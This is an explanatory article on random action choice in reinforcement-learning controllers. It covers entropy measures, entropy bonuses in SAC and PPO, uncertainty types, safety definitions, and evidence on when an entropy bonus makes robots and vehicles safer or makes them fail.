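# Random Action Choice and Safety in Autonomous Control Systems

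## What a random policy is and what its randomness can mean

An autonomous control system is a machine, such as a self-driving car, a drone or a robot arm, that chooses its own movements based on sensor data. Many of these systems compute a probability for every available action and then draw one at random according to those probabilities, so the same situation can lead to different actions. Engineers build in some of this randomness for several reasons, and some of it is unintended. Whether the randomness makes the machine safer or more dangerous depends largely on its source.

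Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error at collecting a numerical reward. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next: the car's position and speed, the obstacle's location and the road's grip. The *actions* are to steer left, steer right, brake or carry on. Each action leads to a new state, and a *reward* scores the step, say +1 for each metre of progress and −100 for a collision. The *policy* is the rule that picks the actions. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) defines it as a function from states to probability distributions over actions, where $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$.

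A stochastic policy assigns a probability to each possible action in a given state and chooses among the actions at random according to those probabilities. A deterministic policy is the special case in which one action in each state has probability one. A stochastic policy can be made deterministic by always taking its most likely action, which gives the *mode policy*. If a car's policy in some state is to brake with probability 0.7, steer left with probability 0.2 and steer right with probability 0.1, its mode policy always brakes in that state.

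### Putting a number on the spread

The usual measure of how spread out the probabilities are is action entropy. For a finite set of actions it is

$$H(\pi(\cdot\mid s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\log_2 \pi(a\mid s),$$

in bits. One certain action gives zero, two equally likely actions give one bit, and four give two. The car that brakes seven times in ten comes out at about 1.16 bits, which is more than a fair coin toss between two actions, even though its behaviour is easier to guess.

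Steering angles are continuous, so their entropy formula uses an integral over a probability density instead of a sum. If the steering angle is uniform over a range of width $w$, the entropy is $\log_2 w$. A range of half a radian has an entropy of −1 bit, but the same range in degrees is 28.6 wide and has an entropy of +4.8 bits. As the range narrows towards a single angle, the entropy falls towards minus infinity, whereas discrete entropy would stop at zero. A continuous entropy therefore means little by itself, but it can still be used to compare two situations measured in the same units.

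A policy's entropy is also defined separately for each state. Taricco (2026) points out in a review, *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, that a policy can be random at every step and still stay in a small region of the state space. For example, a car whose steering jitters constantly may follow much the same path on every trip.

Two training algorithms common in this field, SAC (soft actor-critic) and PPO (proximal policy optimization), differ in how they use entropy. The version of SAC in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) rewards the policy for its entropy as well as for succeeding at the task. PPO limits how far each update can usefully shift the action probabilities, and its core objective has no entropy term, though engineers often add one.

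### Where the spread comes from

Five sources can produce the same spread of probabilities.

1. Exploration noise. A learner that only repeats the best action it has found so far will miss better ones, so engineers make it deviate. The car might follow its policy nine times in ten and pick at random on the tenth. The noise serves the learning, and has no further job once learning stops.

2. An entropy bonus. Here the training objective itself pays for randomness, at a rate called the temperature. Haarnoja and colleagues note that when several actions look equally attractive, the policy gives them equal probability. *Diffusion-Augmented Markov Decision Processes for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has a small test world with two equally good moves: with any positive temperature the best policy uses both, while reward alone is just as high for a policy that picks one and never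 tries the other.

3. A safety budget. Suppose the car must collect as much reward as possible while the expected total of a separate cost stays under a limit (a constrained Markov decision process). A classical theorem by Beutler and Ross, which *Duty-Cycled RSU Sleep Scheduling for Green V2I Corridors* (2026) restates, is that under one average-cost limit the best policy generally mixes two deterministic policies. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *ProSh*, give a tiny case with a budget of 0.5 in which the optimum is a fair coin toss between two actions. Without the toss, the car either breaks the budget or gives up reward.

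4. Several equally good actions. People solve the same task in different ways, and a policy that learns from their demonstrations inherits the variety.

5. Lack of knowledge. The model has seen too little of the present kind of situation to favour one action, and spreads its probability for want of anything better.

A single policy can have several of these sources of randomness at once. Suppose a robot was trained with an entropy bonus, and its task has two good solutions and lighting it has never encountered. Its policy has at least three sources of randomness, all combined in one set of action probabilities.

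All five are different from noise in the world. A car with a deterministic policy has zero action entropy, but when it brakes on a patch of ice it can slide left one day and right the next. *STORI* (Barsainyan, Lim and Liu, 2025) sorts this outside randomness into five types and builds each into Atari games. The game may execute a different action from the one the player chose. Events may happen by chance (in its version of Breakout, the ball bounces off a block without breaking it with probability 0.15). The rules may drift over time, the player may have to work out the true state from an image, or part of the state may be hidden. None of this appears directly in $\pi(a\mid s)$, which describes only the choice of action.

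The two kinds of randomness add up over a whole run. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) writes the entropy of a language-model agent's run from a known start as a sum over steps. Each step contributes the entropy of the policy's action given the history so far, plus the entropy of what the world returns given that action. The sum measures how varied the runs are, not how many of them succeed.

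### The same bit, harmless and harmful

Return to the car and the obstacle, and suppose there is clear road on both sides. Code a left turn as −1, a right turn as +1 and straight ahead, into the obstacle, as 0. The policy steers left or right with probability one half each. Its entropy is

$$-\left(\tfrac12\log_2\tfrac12+\tfrac12\log_2\tfrac12\right)=1\text{ bit},$$

and the car is fine whichever way the coin lands. The mode policy is fine too, given some rule for breaking the tie.

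The average of the two actions is 0, which causes a collision. A common way of training a deterministic policy, minimizing mean squared error, produces that average. If half the demonstrations go left and half go right, a network that always outputs 0 has a mean squared error of 1, which is lower than the error of 2 for a network that always goes left and never hits anything. *RoCUS* (2020) describes this failure in a small simulated robot that navigates by imitation. When the data include both detours, squared-error training moves the prediction to their average, and the robot hits the obstacle.

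A stochastic policy can also fail if its distribution has the wrong shape. *Imitation Learning as $f$-Divergence Minimization* (2019) considers demonstrations that pass a tree on the left or the right with equal probability, and a policy restricted to a single bell curve of fixed width. An objective that heavily penalizes leaving out a demonstrated action makes the curve cover both turns, which puts its peak between them, at the tree. The mode policy, which always takes the most probable action, is then the worst choice available. An objective that penalizes actions the demonstrators would not have taken centers the curve on one side instead.

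How much this reduces performance varies in practice. In *ElevateHead*, Yang (2026) trained policies on a simple two-dimensional task with one, two or four demonstrated routes around an obstacle. With two routes, the five methods that sample a route had a success rate 72 percentage points higher than a method that averages them, though the 95% interval is wide (32 to 93 points). There was almost no gap with one route, and none with two routes when their average was also usable. The pattern did not recur on the other robot tasks Yang tried, so it seems to require distinct routes and a state that doesn't indicate which one to take.

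The coin toss is harmless only if the car sticks to the result. A car that tosses again at every moment, with odds unaffected by its earlier swerve, will probably weave in front of the obstacle, because five independent tosses all agree with probability 1/16. Yang also measured how often a policy switched routes when start positions varied and it chose afresh at every step. A version that often failed to hold its choice switched 1.38 times per episode. A repaired version switched 0.35 times per episode and raised the success rate from 0.74 to 0.91.

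Now suppose the car is on an unfamiliar street in poor light. One side of the obstacle is open road and the other is pavement with people on it, but the vision system cannot tell which is which. The policy again assigns probability one half to each side. The entropy is still one bit, but now half of the draws send the car into pedestrians. Taking the mode doesn't help, since always steering left is wrong on half of such streets. The car should brake or get a better look.

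The two probabilities alone do not distinguish this street from the harmless one. Entropy can also fall while danger rises, as when the vision system mistakes the pavement for road with 99% confidence and the entropy drops to 0.08 bits. Robot policies already show that high entropy can be harmless. *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty* (2026) reports a simulated task in which an arm must put two coffee pots on a stove. Sampled plans differ in which pot to take first and how to approach it, so the entropy across samples rises well above that of other tasks in the same benchmark, even where each individual plan is tightly determined. A measure of uncertainty around the robot's selected plan changes only modestly.

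### Chance and ignorance

Entropy here misses the distinction between what statisticians call *aleatoric* and *epistemic* uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or variety in the world. *JUCAL* (2026) describes it as uncertainty that would remain even for someone who knew the true probabilities exactly. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge and should shrink with more data. Whether a human driver goes left or right is aleatoric for a model that imitates human drivers, because a million more demonstrations would leave the split at fifty-fifty. The confusion of road with pavement is epistemic if more training on such streets would correct it.

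The standard formula splits the total uncertainty about an outcome $Y$, given data $D$, into two parts:

$$H(Y\mid D) = H(Y\mid J, D) + I(J;Y\mid D).$$

$J$ stands for whatever fact is hidden from the model. The first term on the right is the aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain after learning $J$, and the second is the epistemic uncertainty, which learning $J$ would remove. Engineers often approximate the split by training several networks and comparing them. Suppose two networks each give left and right equal probability. Their average has one bit of entropy and so does each network, so the difference, which is the epistemic part, is zero. Suppose instead that one network gives left a probability of one and the other gives right a probability of one. Their average still has one bit of entropy, but each network has zero, so the whole bit is epistemic. A car that carries only one network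 and measures its entropy cannot make this comparison.

The boundary between chance and ignorance is less firm than textbooks suggest. Uncertainty that looks like pure chance can disappear with a new measurement, as *JUCAL* notes; a sensor that detects the height of the kerb might settle the pavement question at once. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the uncertainty more data would remove can differ completely from the mutual-information term $I(J;Y\mid D)$. In Young's example, a hidden fair bit $J$ determines the answer in one region, while all the training data come from a second region where the answers are coin flips unrelated to $J$. By the formula, the first region has one full bit of uncertainty, all of it epistemic. No amount of further data from the second region reduces it, but one observation from the first removes it entirely. Similarly,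 another thousand hours on motorways may teach the car nothing about pavements in a strange town. Young also shows that disagreement between networks can fall to zero while real ignorance remains, which is a problem for anyone who uses that disagreement as a warning sign.

The randomness from exploration noise, entropy bonuses and budget mixes doesn't fit "aleatoric" or "epistemic" very well, because an engineer or a training objective put it there. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) counts the policy's own randomness as aleatoric, alongside random rewards and random transitions. That is reasonable for predicting a run's total reward, but the policy's randomness doesn't measure how uncertain the car's estimate of the road's position is.

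### Three things "safe" can mean

Whether some randomness is safe also depends on the standard used to judge safety. The reward alone is a weak standard because, as Bista (2026) observes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, an agent with a collision penalty of −100 may still choose to collide if it expects to gain more elsewhere. Researchers therefore state safety as a separate condition. Three of the many versions in use matter most here.

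The commonest is an average cost within a budget, $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\big]\le d$, where $c$ is the cost of a step and $d$ the budget. It does not promise that any particular run stays under $d$, as *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is careful to say of its own guarantee. (That guarantee holds "with high probability", but the probability concerns whether learning goes well, so it is no bound on the share of bad runs.)

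A bounded chance of violation per run requires that $\Pr[\text{the run ever enters an unsafe state}]\le\delta$. Suppose one car has one scrape in every tenth run and another has ten scrapes in every hundredth run. Both average 0.1 scrapes per run, but the chance of a violation is 10% for the first car and 1% for the second. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, stress that limiting the average is not equivalent to limiting the chance of violation. However, the chance of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so keeping the expected number below $\delta$ also keeps the chance below $\delta$. This can be stricter than necessary. With $\delta=0.05$, the second car would fail the limit on its average but easily meet the limit on its chance of violation.

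The strictest meaning of safety is a violation probability of zero. *SB-TRPO* (2025) argues for aiming at this where any violation is a catastrophe, because a positive violation budget permits what the designer wants to rule out.

A policy that sometimes chooses a fatal action can satisfy a limit on average harm if the limit is high enough, and a limit on the probability of harm if it chooses that action rarely enough. It cannot satisfy a requirement that the probability of harm be zero. A policy that randomly picks one of two clear sides of an obstacle and then keeps to that side satisfies all three conditions.

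## How an entropy bonus can make a controller safer

An entropy bonus rewards a controller for acting randomly, which can indirectly make it safer. A controller that acts randomly at the edge of a cliff will fall. If falling carries a large penalty, the controller earns more by staying away from the edge, where it can act randomly without falling. That distance also gives it room to recover from a gust of wind or a sticky motor.

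### From the bonus to the policy

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. The entropy-regularized version adds a term at every step:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[(r_0+\alpha H_0)+\gamma\,(r_1+\alpha H_1)+\gamma^2(r_2+\alpha H_2)+\cdots\Big].$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $H_t$ the action entropy in the state the controller has reached by then, and $\alpha$ the temperature. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number just below 1, makes later terms count for less. Papers in this area use natural logarithms, so an even choice among four actions has an entropy of $\ln 4\approx1.39$ instead of 2 bits. At $\alpha=0$ the bonus vanishes. Haarnoja and colleagues point out that the effect of the temperature depends on the size of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the best policy as dividing the temperature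 by ten, so a temperature of 1 means little without the scale of the rewards.

Two quantities lead from this objective to a policy. The soft value $V(s)$ is the expected total of rewards and bonuses from state $s$ onwards. The soft action value is

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big],$$

which is what the controller can expect after taking action $a$ and landing in the next state $s'$. $Q$ leaves out the bonus for the current state, because that bonus depends on the whole distribution and not on which action comes up. So in each state the best policy maximizes

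$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\,H(\pi(\cdot\mid s)).$$

Setting the derivative for each probability to zero, with a multiplier to keep the sum at one, gives $\ln\pi(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)/\alpha+\text{constant}$. Hence

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)}{\sum_b\exp(Q(s,b)/\alpha)},\qquad V(s)=\alpha\ln\sum_b\exp(Q(s,b)/\alpha).$$

The formula on the left is the softmax policy. It gives better actions more probability, and the temperature determines how much more. The formula on the right is a softened maximum. As $\alpha$ goes to zero it approaches the largest $Q$, and with $n$ equally good actions it equals their common $Q$ plus $\alpha\ln n$. A state with four equally good actions is therefore worth $1.39\alpha$ more than a state with one such action, even if both lead to the same reward, and the safety argument depends on this difference.

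### How SAC sets the temperature

*Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Kleuker, Ponse et al., 2026) describes SAC as one of the most widely adopted algorithms in deep reinforcement learning and credits its entropy term with improving robustness. SAC alternates between training two kinds of neural network. The *critic* estimates $Q$. For each stored step of experience, training moves its estimate towards $r+\gamma\,(Q(s',a')-\alpha\ln\pi(a'\mid s'))$, where $a'$ is drawn from the current policy in the next state $s'$. The *actor* is the policy, usually a bell curve whose centre and width depend on the state. Training moves it towards the bell curve closest to the softmax of the critic's values.

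Picking a good temperature by hand is hard, because the rewards a controller collects change as it improves. Haarnoja and colleagues therefore let the designer choose a minimum average entropy $\bar H$ instead. The problem becomes to maximize reward subject to that minimum, and the temperature becomes the price of the constraint. SAC adjusts the temperature by small steps that reduce

$$J(\alpha)=\alpha\,\big(\mathbb{E}[H(\pi(\cdot\mid s))]-\bar H\big).$$

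The temperature falls when the policy is more random than the target and rises when it is less random. The default target entropy is minus the number of action dimensions, for example −6 for a simulated running robot with six motors. If each motor command ranges from −1 to 1, a target of −1 per dimension corresponds to an even spread over about 18% of the range.

The entropy target applies to the average over states, so a policy can be almost deterministic where one action is clearly best and more random elsewhere. Haarnoja and colleagues rejected a fixed entropy in every state because it would prevent this. But the tuning rule adjusts the temperature only to meet the entropy target and includes no measure of safety.

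### Staying where there are ways out

The connection between the bonus and safety limits comes from Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*. An action is viable if the controller can still avoid failure for ever after taking it. A safe policy gives no probability to any other action, and the entropy of a choice among $n$ options is at most $\ln n$. So for a safe policy

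$$H(\pi(\cdot\mid s))\le\ln(\text{number of viable actions in } s).$$

With four viable actions, the maximum entropy is 1.39 nats. Next to a cliff, where one of the four moves is fatal, it is 1.10, and on a ledge with only one viable action it is zero. A controller therefore gets a smaller bonus for each step it spends in such places. Because $V$ includes future bonuses, states that tend to lead to these places also have lower value, though the effect fades with distance.

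Suppose a car can reach its destination by a ledge or by a broad road, both ten steps long. The ledge has one viable action at each step. The broad road has four, all equally good. The ledge earns 5 more reward. Leaving out discounting, the ledge is worth 5 and the broad road $10\alpha\ln4$, so the softmax policy picks the broad road over the ledge with odds of

$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{10\alpha\ln 4-5}{\alpha}\Big)=4^{10}\,e^{-5/\alpha}.$$

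There are $4^{10}$, or about a million, ways to drive the broad road and one way to drive the ledge. At temperature 0.2, the odds favor the ledge by about 69,000 to 1. They are even at 0.36 and favor the broad road by 48 to 1 at 0.5. At 0.36 and above, the mode policy also takes the broad road, so the car keeps its margin even if the engineers switch off randomness after training.

Massiani and colleagues show why counting the viable actions along a route is a poor substitute for measuring the policy's entropy. A state may offer many viable actions, most of which lead to places with hardly any way out. A plain count rewards a policy just for passing through such a state. With an entropy bonus, the policy earns the bonus only for options it uses with some probability, so it must sometimes take the actions that lead to those places to earn the bonus for them.

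They also prove that a higher temperature never lowers the total entropy of the best safe policy. The proof is short. Let $G_\alpha$ and $S_\alpha$ be the expected reward and expected total entropy of the best policy at temperature $\alpha$, and let $\beta$ be a higher temperature. Each policy is best at its own temperature, so

$$G_\alpha+\alpha S_\alpha\ge G_\beta+\alpha S_\beta\quad\text{and}\quad G_\beta+\beta S_\beta\ge G_\alpha+\beta S_\alpha.$$

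Adding the two inequalities gives $(\beta-\alpha)(S_\beta-S_\alpha)\ge0$, so $S_\beta\ge S_\alpha$. This proves a result only about entropy. Massiani and colleagues rely on experiments for the further claim that more entropy makes a controller better at withstanding disturbances.

The simplest example is a small grid with a cliff in the middle of its bottom row. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, loses 1 per step, and has to reach the right-hand column. In the "fenced" version, the moves into the cliff are removed, so the agent cannot fall or be penalized for falling, and a cell beside the cliff has three actions instead of four. The most likely path still moves away from the cliff as the temperature rises, and takes longer to reach the target. When entropy is the only reward, the most likely moves from the left side of the grid lead to the top left corner instead of the target.

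The other two experiments use SAC with a fixed temperature, a penalty for failing, and no disturbance during training. The tests run the mode policy with random noise added to every action. One task is a pendulum that starts upright and fails at a lean of 90 degrees. The reward is highest at 40 degrees, where the motor is too weak to hold the pendulum, so it draws the controller towards the angle past which it can't recover. The other task is the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward and staying upright. The table gives the share of episodes without a failure, averaged over 25 training runs with 100 test episodes each. Noise of 2.0 for the pendulum, or 1.0 for the Hopper, equals the strongest command the controller can give.

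| Temperature | Pendulum, noise 1.0 | Pendulum, noise 2.0 | Hopper, no noise | Hopper, noise 0.5 | Hopper, noise 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 93% | 31% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 42% | 100% | 54% | 14% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 63% | 100% | 92% | 42% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 61% | 89% | 83% | 48% |

The gain is large. On the pendulum, it occurs because the controller holds the pendulum closer to upright at higher temperatures, which keeps it further from the failure limit. The gain also levels off. At temperature 1.0, the Hopper fails in 11% of episodes with no disturbance, and results vary widely between training runs (the standard deviation is above 30 percentage points in many of the noisy Hopper tests).

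The entropy bonus also reduces performance. The upright pendulum earns less reward because the task was to lean. The Hopper's gait gets slower, and at high temperatures some training runs produce a robot that stands still and collects only the reward for being upright. Massiani and colleagues call this arguably the most robust behaviour. The table counts standing still as a success, so part of the improvement at high temperatures may come from robots that no longer perform the task.

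A second complication is that episodes in these two tasks end at failure, which cuts off all future bonuses. According to the paper, this acts as an additional penalty that grows with the temperature. Controllers with higher temperatures therefore had both a larger bonus and a stronger deterrent to failure, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

Massiani and colleagues advise against gradually lowering the temperature during training if the aim is robustness. SAC's automatic tuning often lowers it from a high starting value as the policy settles. An engineer who wants the margin from the cliff has to hold the temperature constant, or at least check its final value.

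### Penalty against temperature

The entropy limit assumed a policy that never takes an unviable action. A learner generally doesn't know in advance which actions are unviable, so engineers penalize failure during training. Without an entropy bonus, a large enough finite penalty can make the best policies the same as if failure were forbidden. With a bonus, no finite penalty does this, because the softmax gives every action some probability, however bad it is.

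Take a state with two actions, one safe with value 0 and one unsafe with value −5. The softmax policy takes the unsafe action with probability

$$\frac{e^{-5/\alpha}}{1+e^{-5/\alpha}},$$

which is 0.7% at temperature 1 and 27% at temperature 5. The mode policy takes the safe action at both temperatures. Even 0.7% adds up if the situation keeps recurring, since a controller that meets this choice 100 times has a 49% chance of taking the unsafe action at least once. At 27%, ten meetings are enough for a 96% chance. To get back to 0.7% at temperature 5, the unsafe action would need a value of −25. In general, holding its probability at $\delta$ takes a gap in value of $\alpha\ln\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}$, so the gap has to grow in proportion to the temperature.

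Massiani and colleagues prove that, for any $\delta>0$ and any temperature, a large enough penalty makes the best policy give each unviable action a probability of at most $\delta$ in every state from which the controller can still avoid failure. A large enough penalty also brings the policy's probabilities for viable actions arbitrarily close to those of the best policy under a strict ban on failure. The mode, or most likely action, is therefore safe once $\delta$ is small enough. With four actions, for example, the most likely one has a probability of at least one quarter, so it must be viable if every unviable action has a probability below one quarter. So a finite penalty can reduce the chance of harm to zero if the controller always takes the mode, but not if it samples from the policy.

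The required size of the penalty depends on how long it is delayed, as well as on the temperature. A car may be going too fast to avoid a crash perhaps twenty steps before the crash happens. If the penalty arrives only at the crash, discounting reduces its effect on the decision that caused it. With $\gamma=0.95$ and a delay of twenty steps, the penalty must be 2.8 times as large as it would be with no delay, and this factor grows exponentially with the delay. Applying the penalty earlier helps, if the designer can tell when a crash has become unavoidable. Simply choosing an enormous penalty can make neural network training numerically unstable.

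The proof covers a finite set of states and actions in a world without randomness. The pendulum and the Hopper have continuous states and actions, so they test the idea outside the theorem's conditions. The theorem establishes that the mode is safe when the world behaves as it did in training, but the evidence that the mode resists added noise comes only from experiments.

### Guarantees against a changed reward or a changed world

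Four years earlier, Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, had proved a different kind of robustness. They imagine an adversary who knows the policy's probabilities and then changes the reward, within a budget, so as to hurt the policy as much as possible. For a single decision the budget limits the new reward $\tilde r$ by

$$\ln\sum_a\exp\big(r(a)-\tilde r(a)\big)\le\epsilon.$$

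Because of the exponential, a deep cut to the reward of one action uses up the budget quickly. In the smallest example, two options are worth 2 and 1, and the adversary has a budget of $\ln2$. A policy's worst-case expected reward is then its ordinary expected reward, plus its entropy, minus $\ln2$. Always taking the better option guarantees only 1.31, since the adversary can direct every cut at that option. Choosing by coin toss guarantees 1.5. The softmax policy at temperature 1 takes the better option 73% of the time and guarantees 1.62, the most any policy can. Eysenbach and Levine prove that for whole runs, too, the entropy-regularized objective equals, up to a constant, the worst-case reward over a set of similar reward functions.

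For safety, changes in how the world responds matter more: a heavier load, say, or a wet road. Here the guarantee comes with a condition. To do well on a reward $r$ in many possible worlds, the designer has to train on a different and more pessimistic reward,

$$\bar r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})=\tfrac1T\log r(s_t,a_t)+H[s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t],$$

where $T$ is the length of the run and the last term is the randomness of the world's response to the action. The logarithm makes low rewards hurt far more than high rewards help. The entropy term favours places where the world is already unpredictable, which leaves an adversary less to exploit. The theorem states that the policy's score on $\bar r$ in the training world, after a simple transformation, is a lower bound on its score on $r$ in the worst world that the adversary may choose. A corollary gives a similar bound for the plain reward without the bonus.

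The set of worlds covered grows with the policy's entropy. For discrete actions, the adversary's budget is at least the number of steps times the average action entropy, so a run of 100 steps with an average entropy of 0.5 per step gives a budget of at least 50. Raising the temperature therefore enlarges the set, but it does not guarantee a high return in the worlds covered.

These conditions are demanding. The reward must be positive for the logarithm to exist, so a collision penalty of −100 cannot be used unchanged. The world's randomness is hard to estimate unless it is the same everywhere, in which case its term is constant and can be dropped. The adversary's budget applies only on average, so the adversary can use all of it in a few states. Eysenbach and Levine add that their set of worlds differs from the sets control engineers normally use, and that entropy-regularized training may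 not be robust in those more familiar senses.

Their experiments still show an effect with ordinary rewards. In one task, a simulated robot had to insert a peg into a hole, and the experimenters used a search program to look for the most damaging shift of the hole. Policies trained with and without the bonus almost always succeeded under small shifts. At 1.5 and 2 centimetres, only the policy trained with the bonus still succeeded, and beyond that neither did. In a pushing task where the experimenters moved the puck mid-run, only the policy with the highest temperature coped with the larger displacements. Work by Haarnoja and colleagues on a real robot provides some further support. They trained a four-legged robot on flat ground for about two hours, and it then walked on a slope, pushed through wooden blocks and stepped down stairs. They credit the entropy bonus, but they did not train the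 same robot without it for comparison.

Part of the protection in Eysenbach and Levine's tasks comes from random variation in the route rather than from a margin like the one at the cliff. A policy trained with the bonus pushes the puck along many routes, so when a new barrier blocks some of them, others still reach the goal. This benefit depends on drawing actions at random, and some draws still hit the barrier. The policy also varies its randomness by place. In a navigation task with penalty zones near the start, its entropy is low beside those zones and higher later in the run. Adding the same noise everywhere to a policy trained without the bonus also got it past a new obstacle, but only by sending it into the penalty zones.

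The 2021 theorems concern return, and maintaining a high return under disturbance does not guarantee avoiding failure. Suppose a delivery robot earns 100 on a good run and −100 on a crash. If strong wind raises its crash rate from zero to 2%, its average return falls only from 100 to 96. A second robot slows down in the wind, which cuts its return from 100 to 50, but it never crashes. Massiani and colleagues explicitly distinguish these two goals. They want the controller to avoid failure states under disturbance, and they accept a lower return in exchange.

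### Whether the bonus has to count the future

SAC uses the entropy bonus in two places. In the actor's update, it rewards spreading probability across actions in the current state. In the critic's values, it also rewards reaching states where the policy can do so later. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, removed the bonus from the critic, kept it in the actor, and called the result SACLite.

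Across a large set of simulated control tasks, SACLite did about as well as SAC or better. Six navigation tasks with hazards had a limit of one violation per 2,000 steps. By the end of training, SACLite met the limit on all six, while SAC struggled on the two that involve pushing an object. Yu and colleagues also recreated Eysenbach and Levine's test with the unexpected obstacle. Over 500 episodes, SACLite scored 9.68 and SAC scored 9.46. A perfect run without the obstacle would score about 10.3. In some tasks, the future bonus was harmful because it rewarded a robot for prolonging the episode.

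This is a problem for the viability argument, which depends entirely on future entropy. In the two-road example, removing the bonus from the critic leaves nothing to offset the broad road's lower reward. At temperature 0.5, the odds change from 48 to 1 in favour of the broad road to about 22,000 to 1 against it.

That example forbids falling, but if falling is penalized instead, a controller can learn caution in another way. SACLite's critic still evaluates a policy that acts at random. Such a policy sometimes falls when it is near a cliff, so the critic gives the edge a low value even without an entropy bonus. Massiani and colleagues recall a textbook case in which a learner that evaluates its own noisy behaviour takes the path away from the cliff, while one that evaluates the best possible action walks along the edge. SACLite may get some of its robustness in the same way.

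Yu and colleagues' obstacle test cannot settle the question because it is a single task, scored by return, on which the two methods differ by about 2%. Massiani and colleagues did not train a version with the bonus in the actor alone.

Later work has mostly treated the question as one about performance. *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (Asad, Babanezhad and Vaswani, 2025) examined the version of SAC for discrete actions, which does poorly on Atari games. With automatic temperature tuning, removing the entropy bonus from the critic raised its performance above a standard baseline across 20 games. With a fixed temperature tuned separately for each game, both versions could do well. This suggests that the poor performance comes from combining the future bonus with a changing temperature. The pendulum and Hopper experiments used a fixed temperature. Asad and colleagues measured game scores,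 not failures, and leave continuous control to future work. Their convergence proof also contains an error term that grows with the difference between the actor's and the critic's temperatures, so a learner without the future bonus is not guaranteed to reach the same optimum as the full objective.

In *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025) trained PPO controllers for chaotic physical systems at five entropy levels, with ten controllers per level, and then added noise to what the controllers observed. They measured the relative rise in cost, so this is again evidence about robustness of return. Training with an entropy bonus made the controllers more robust to the noise, but in one of the systems the benefit peaked at an intermediate entropy level and then declined. Standard PPO applies the bonus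 only when it updates the policy, so this result fits Yu and colleagues' view that robustness does not need the future term.

Kleuker and colleagues kept the bonus in the critic in all their variants of SAC, and compared them in roughly 27,000 training runs on fourteen tasks. Learning from longer stretches of stored experience, with every future entropy term included, improved performance, most clearly in continuous control, although an earlier study had found those terms destabilizing. The future bonus therefore does not necessarily harm learning, but they did not test how removing it affects safety. A direct test of the viability argument would require repeating the pendulum and Hopper experiments with the bonus only in the actor and counting the failures.

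## How an entropy bonus can make a controller fail

An entropy bonus steers a controller away from states where few actions work, but some tasks require passing through them. A drone knocked off balance may need nearly exact thrust from each rotor. A fast car drifting wide in a bend may have only one combination of braking and steering that brings it back. The bonus is low in these states because the controller has to be precise. Once the drone can no longer recover, every command is equally useless, so the controller can act randomly without doing any worse, and the bonus is high. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) shows that this difference in the bonus can outweigh the reward for succeeding.

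### A state where every action is equally bad

In the paper's toy problem, an agent makes two decisions. It first picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number takes it to a good state, and any other number takes it to a doomed state. In either state, it then picks another number from the same range. In the good state, a number between −0.1 and 0.1 earns +1 and anything else earns −20. In the doomed state, every number earns −1. The temperature is 1 and the discount factor is 0.99. An agent that maximizes only reward goes to the good state and picks a number near zero.

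With continuous actions, the sum in the formula for the soft value becomes an integral:

$$V(\text{good})=\ln\Big(\int_{-0.1}^{0.1}e^{1}\,da+\int_{0.1<|a|\le 1}e^{-20}\,da\Big)=\ln\big(0.2\,e+1.8\,e^{-20}\big)\approx-0.609,$$

$$V(\text{doomed})=\ln\int_{-1}^{1}e^{-1}\,da=\ln\big(2\,e^{-1}\big)\approx-0.307.$$

After one step of discounting, a negative first number is worth −0.603 and any other −0.304, so the doomed state looks better.

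Under the softmax policy, the doomed state has a higher value than the good state because its entropy is higher. The good state's value is a reward of 1 plus an entropy of $\ln 0.2\approx-1.61$, while the doomed state's value is a reward of −1 plus an entropy of $\ln 2\approx0.69$. The good state's reward is higher by 2, but its entropy is lower by $\ln 10\approx2.30$ because its usable range is a tenth as wide. The risk of missing the narrow band has almost no effect on this comparison, since the policy misses about seven times in a billion in the good state.

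By the softmax formula, the best policy at temperature 1 enters the doomed state 57% of the time and earns −0.15 on average. Switching off the randomness after training protects a controller beside a cliff, but here it produces the mode policy, which enters the doomed state every time and earns −1.

When Zhang and colleagues trained SAC on the problem, the centre of its bell curve settled in the middle of the doomed half, and almost every run ended with −1. PPO, which they ran without an entropy bonus, learned to go to the good state. A bell curve makes the trap worse because its tails have to fit inside the narrow band too. SAC's curve had a standard deviation of 0.027 in the good state and 0.877 in the doomed one.

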